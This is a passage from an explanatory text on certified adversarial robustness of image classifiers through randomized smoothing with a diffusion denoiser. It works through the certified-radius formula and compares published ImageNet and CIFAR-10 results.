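The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

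$$R = 0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.$$

#### Why no attack can get around it

An attacker who adds $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The two clouds overlap, which limits how much each label's share of the votes can change.

The worst case for the winning label occurs when the noisy images that receive it all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and the attack moves the cloud towards the other side. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows that no other arrangement loses more votes. In this case, the winner's probability falls to

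$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

and the runner-up's can rise at most to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. Setting the two equal gives the formula for $R$. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.32 shifts the cloud by 1.28 standard deviations, and both probabilities could reach 50%.

The proof uses only the noise and the two probabilities. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker knows every weight of the denoiser and classifier, whether or not their gradients are useful. It also holds if the denoiser has adversarial examples, because the proof assumes the worst possible arrangement of labels. But the attacker must not be able to predict the noise, and the guarantee covers only the vote, not the label of a single noisy copy.

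The system can't compute $p_A$ exactly, so it estimates a value that $p_A$ almost certainly exceeds. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and an allowed error probability of 0.1%, 100 unanimous votes guarantee a radius of about 0.38, and 100,000 guarantee about 0.95. Every vote requires a pass through both the denoiser and the classifier, so a large guaranteed radius takes a lot of computation.

#### More noise, a wider radius and lower accuracy

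If the probabilities stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, doubling $\sigma$ to 0.5 would double the radius to 0.64. But extra noise hides more of the image, and if the probabilities became 0.7 and 0.3, the radius would be 0.26, smaller than at $\sigma = 0.25$. With still more noise, the wrong label might become the most probable. Choosing the noise level for a diffusion purifier involves a similar tradeoff, but here a better denoiser directly widens the guaranteed radius by raising $p_A$.

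On ImageNet, adding a denoiser can substantially raise certified accuracy, the share of images for which the vote is correct and the guaranteed radius is at least a stated size. At a radius of 0.5, Salman and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33% by adding a denoiser. Cohen and colleagues had earlier reached 49% by training the classifier on noisy images.

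In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) then paired a stronger classifier with a diffusion model as the denoiser, both already trained by others, and reached 71%. The table gives their ImageNet results at three noise levels.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 0.5 | 71.1% |
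| 0.5 | 77.1% | 1.0 | 54.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 2.0 | 29.5% |

The diffusion model ran for a single step, which gives a blurry estimate of the clean image. Running it for more steps gave sharper images but lower accuracy, because the model sometimes invented detail that belonged to another class.

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 above 80% at a radius of 0.25 and above 70% at 0.5. The diffusion model classifies the noisy images itself, so the method doesn't need a separate classifier.

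These guarantees are hard to compare with most of the earlier results, which use L-infinity budgets. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.5. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against a change to every value only if each value changes by less than about a third of one brightness level.

DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, so a vote over many of its outputs would have a provable guarantee too. At $t^* = 0.1$, the noise corresponds to $\sigma \approx 0.17$ on the 0-to-1 scale. Even if 100,000 votes all agreed, the guaranteed radius would be only about 0.65, which is too small to cover every attack at 8/255.

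CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a closer comparison. The best adversarially trained classifier that Croce and colleagues list for that budget has 95.5% clean accuracy and 85.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. DiffPure kept 77.7% accuracy against an attack using exact gradients. A stronger attack could lower either of these robust accuracies, but the certified figure of just over 70% is a minimum for every attack within the budget, apart from the small statistical error in counting votes.
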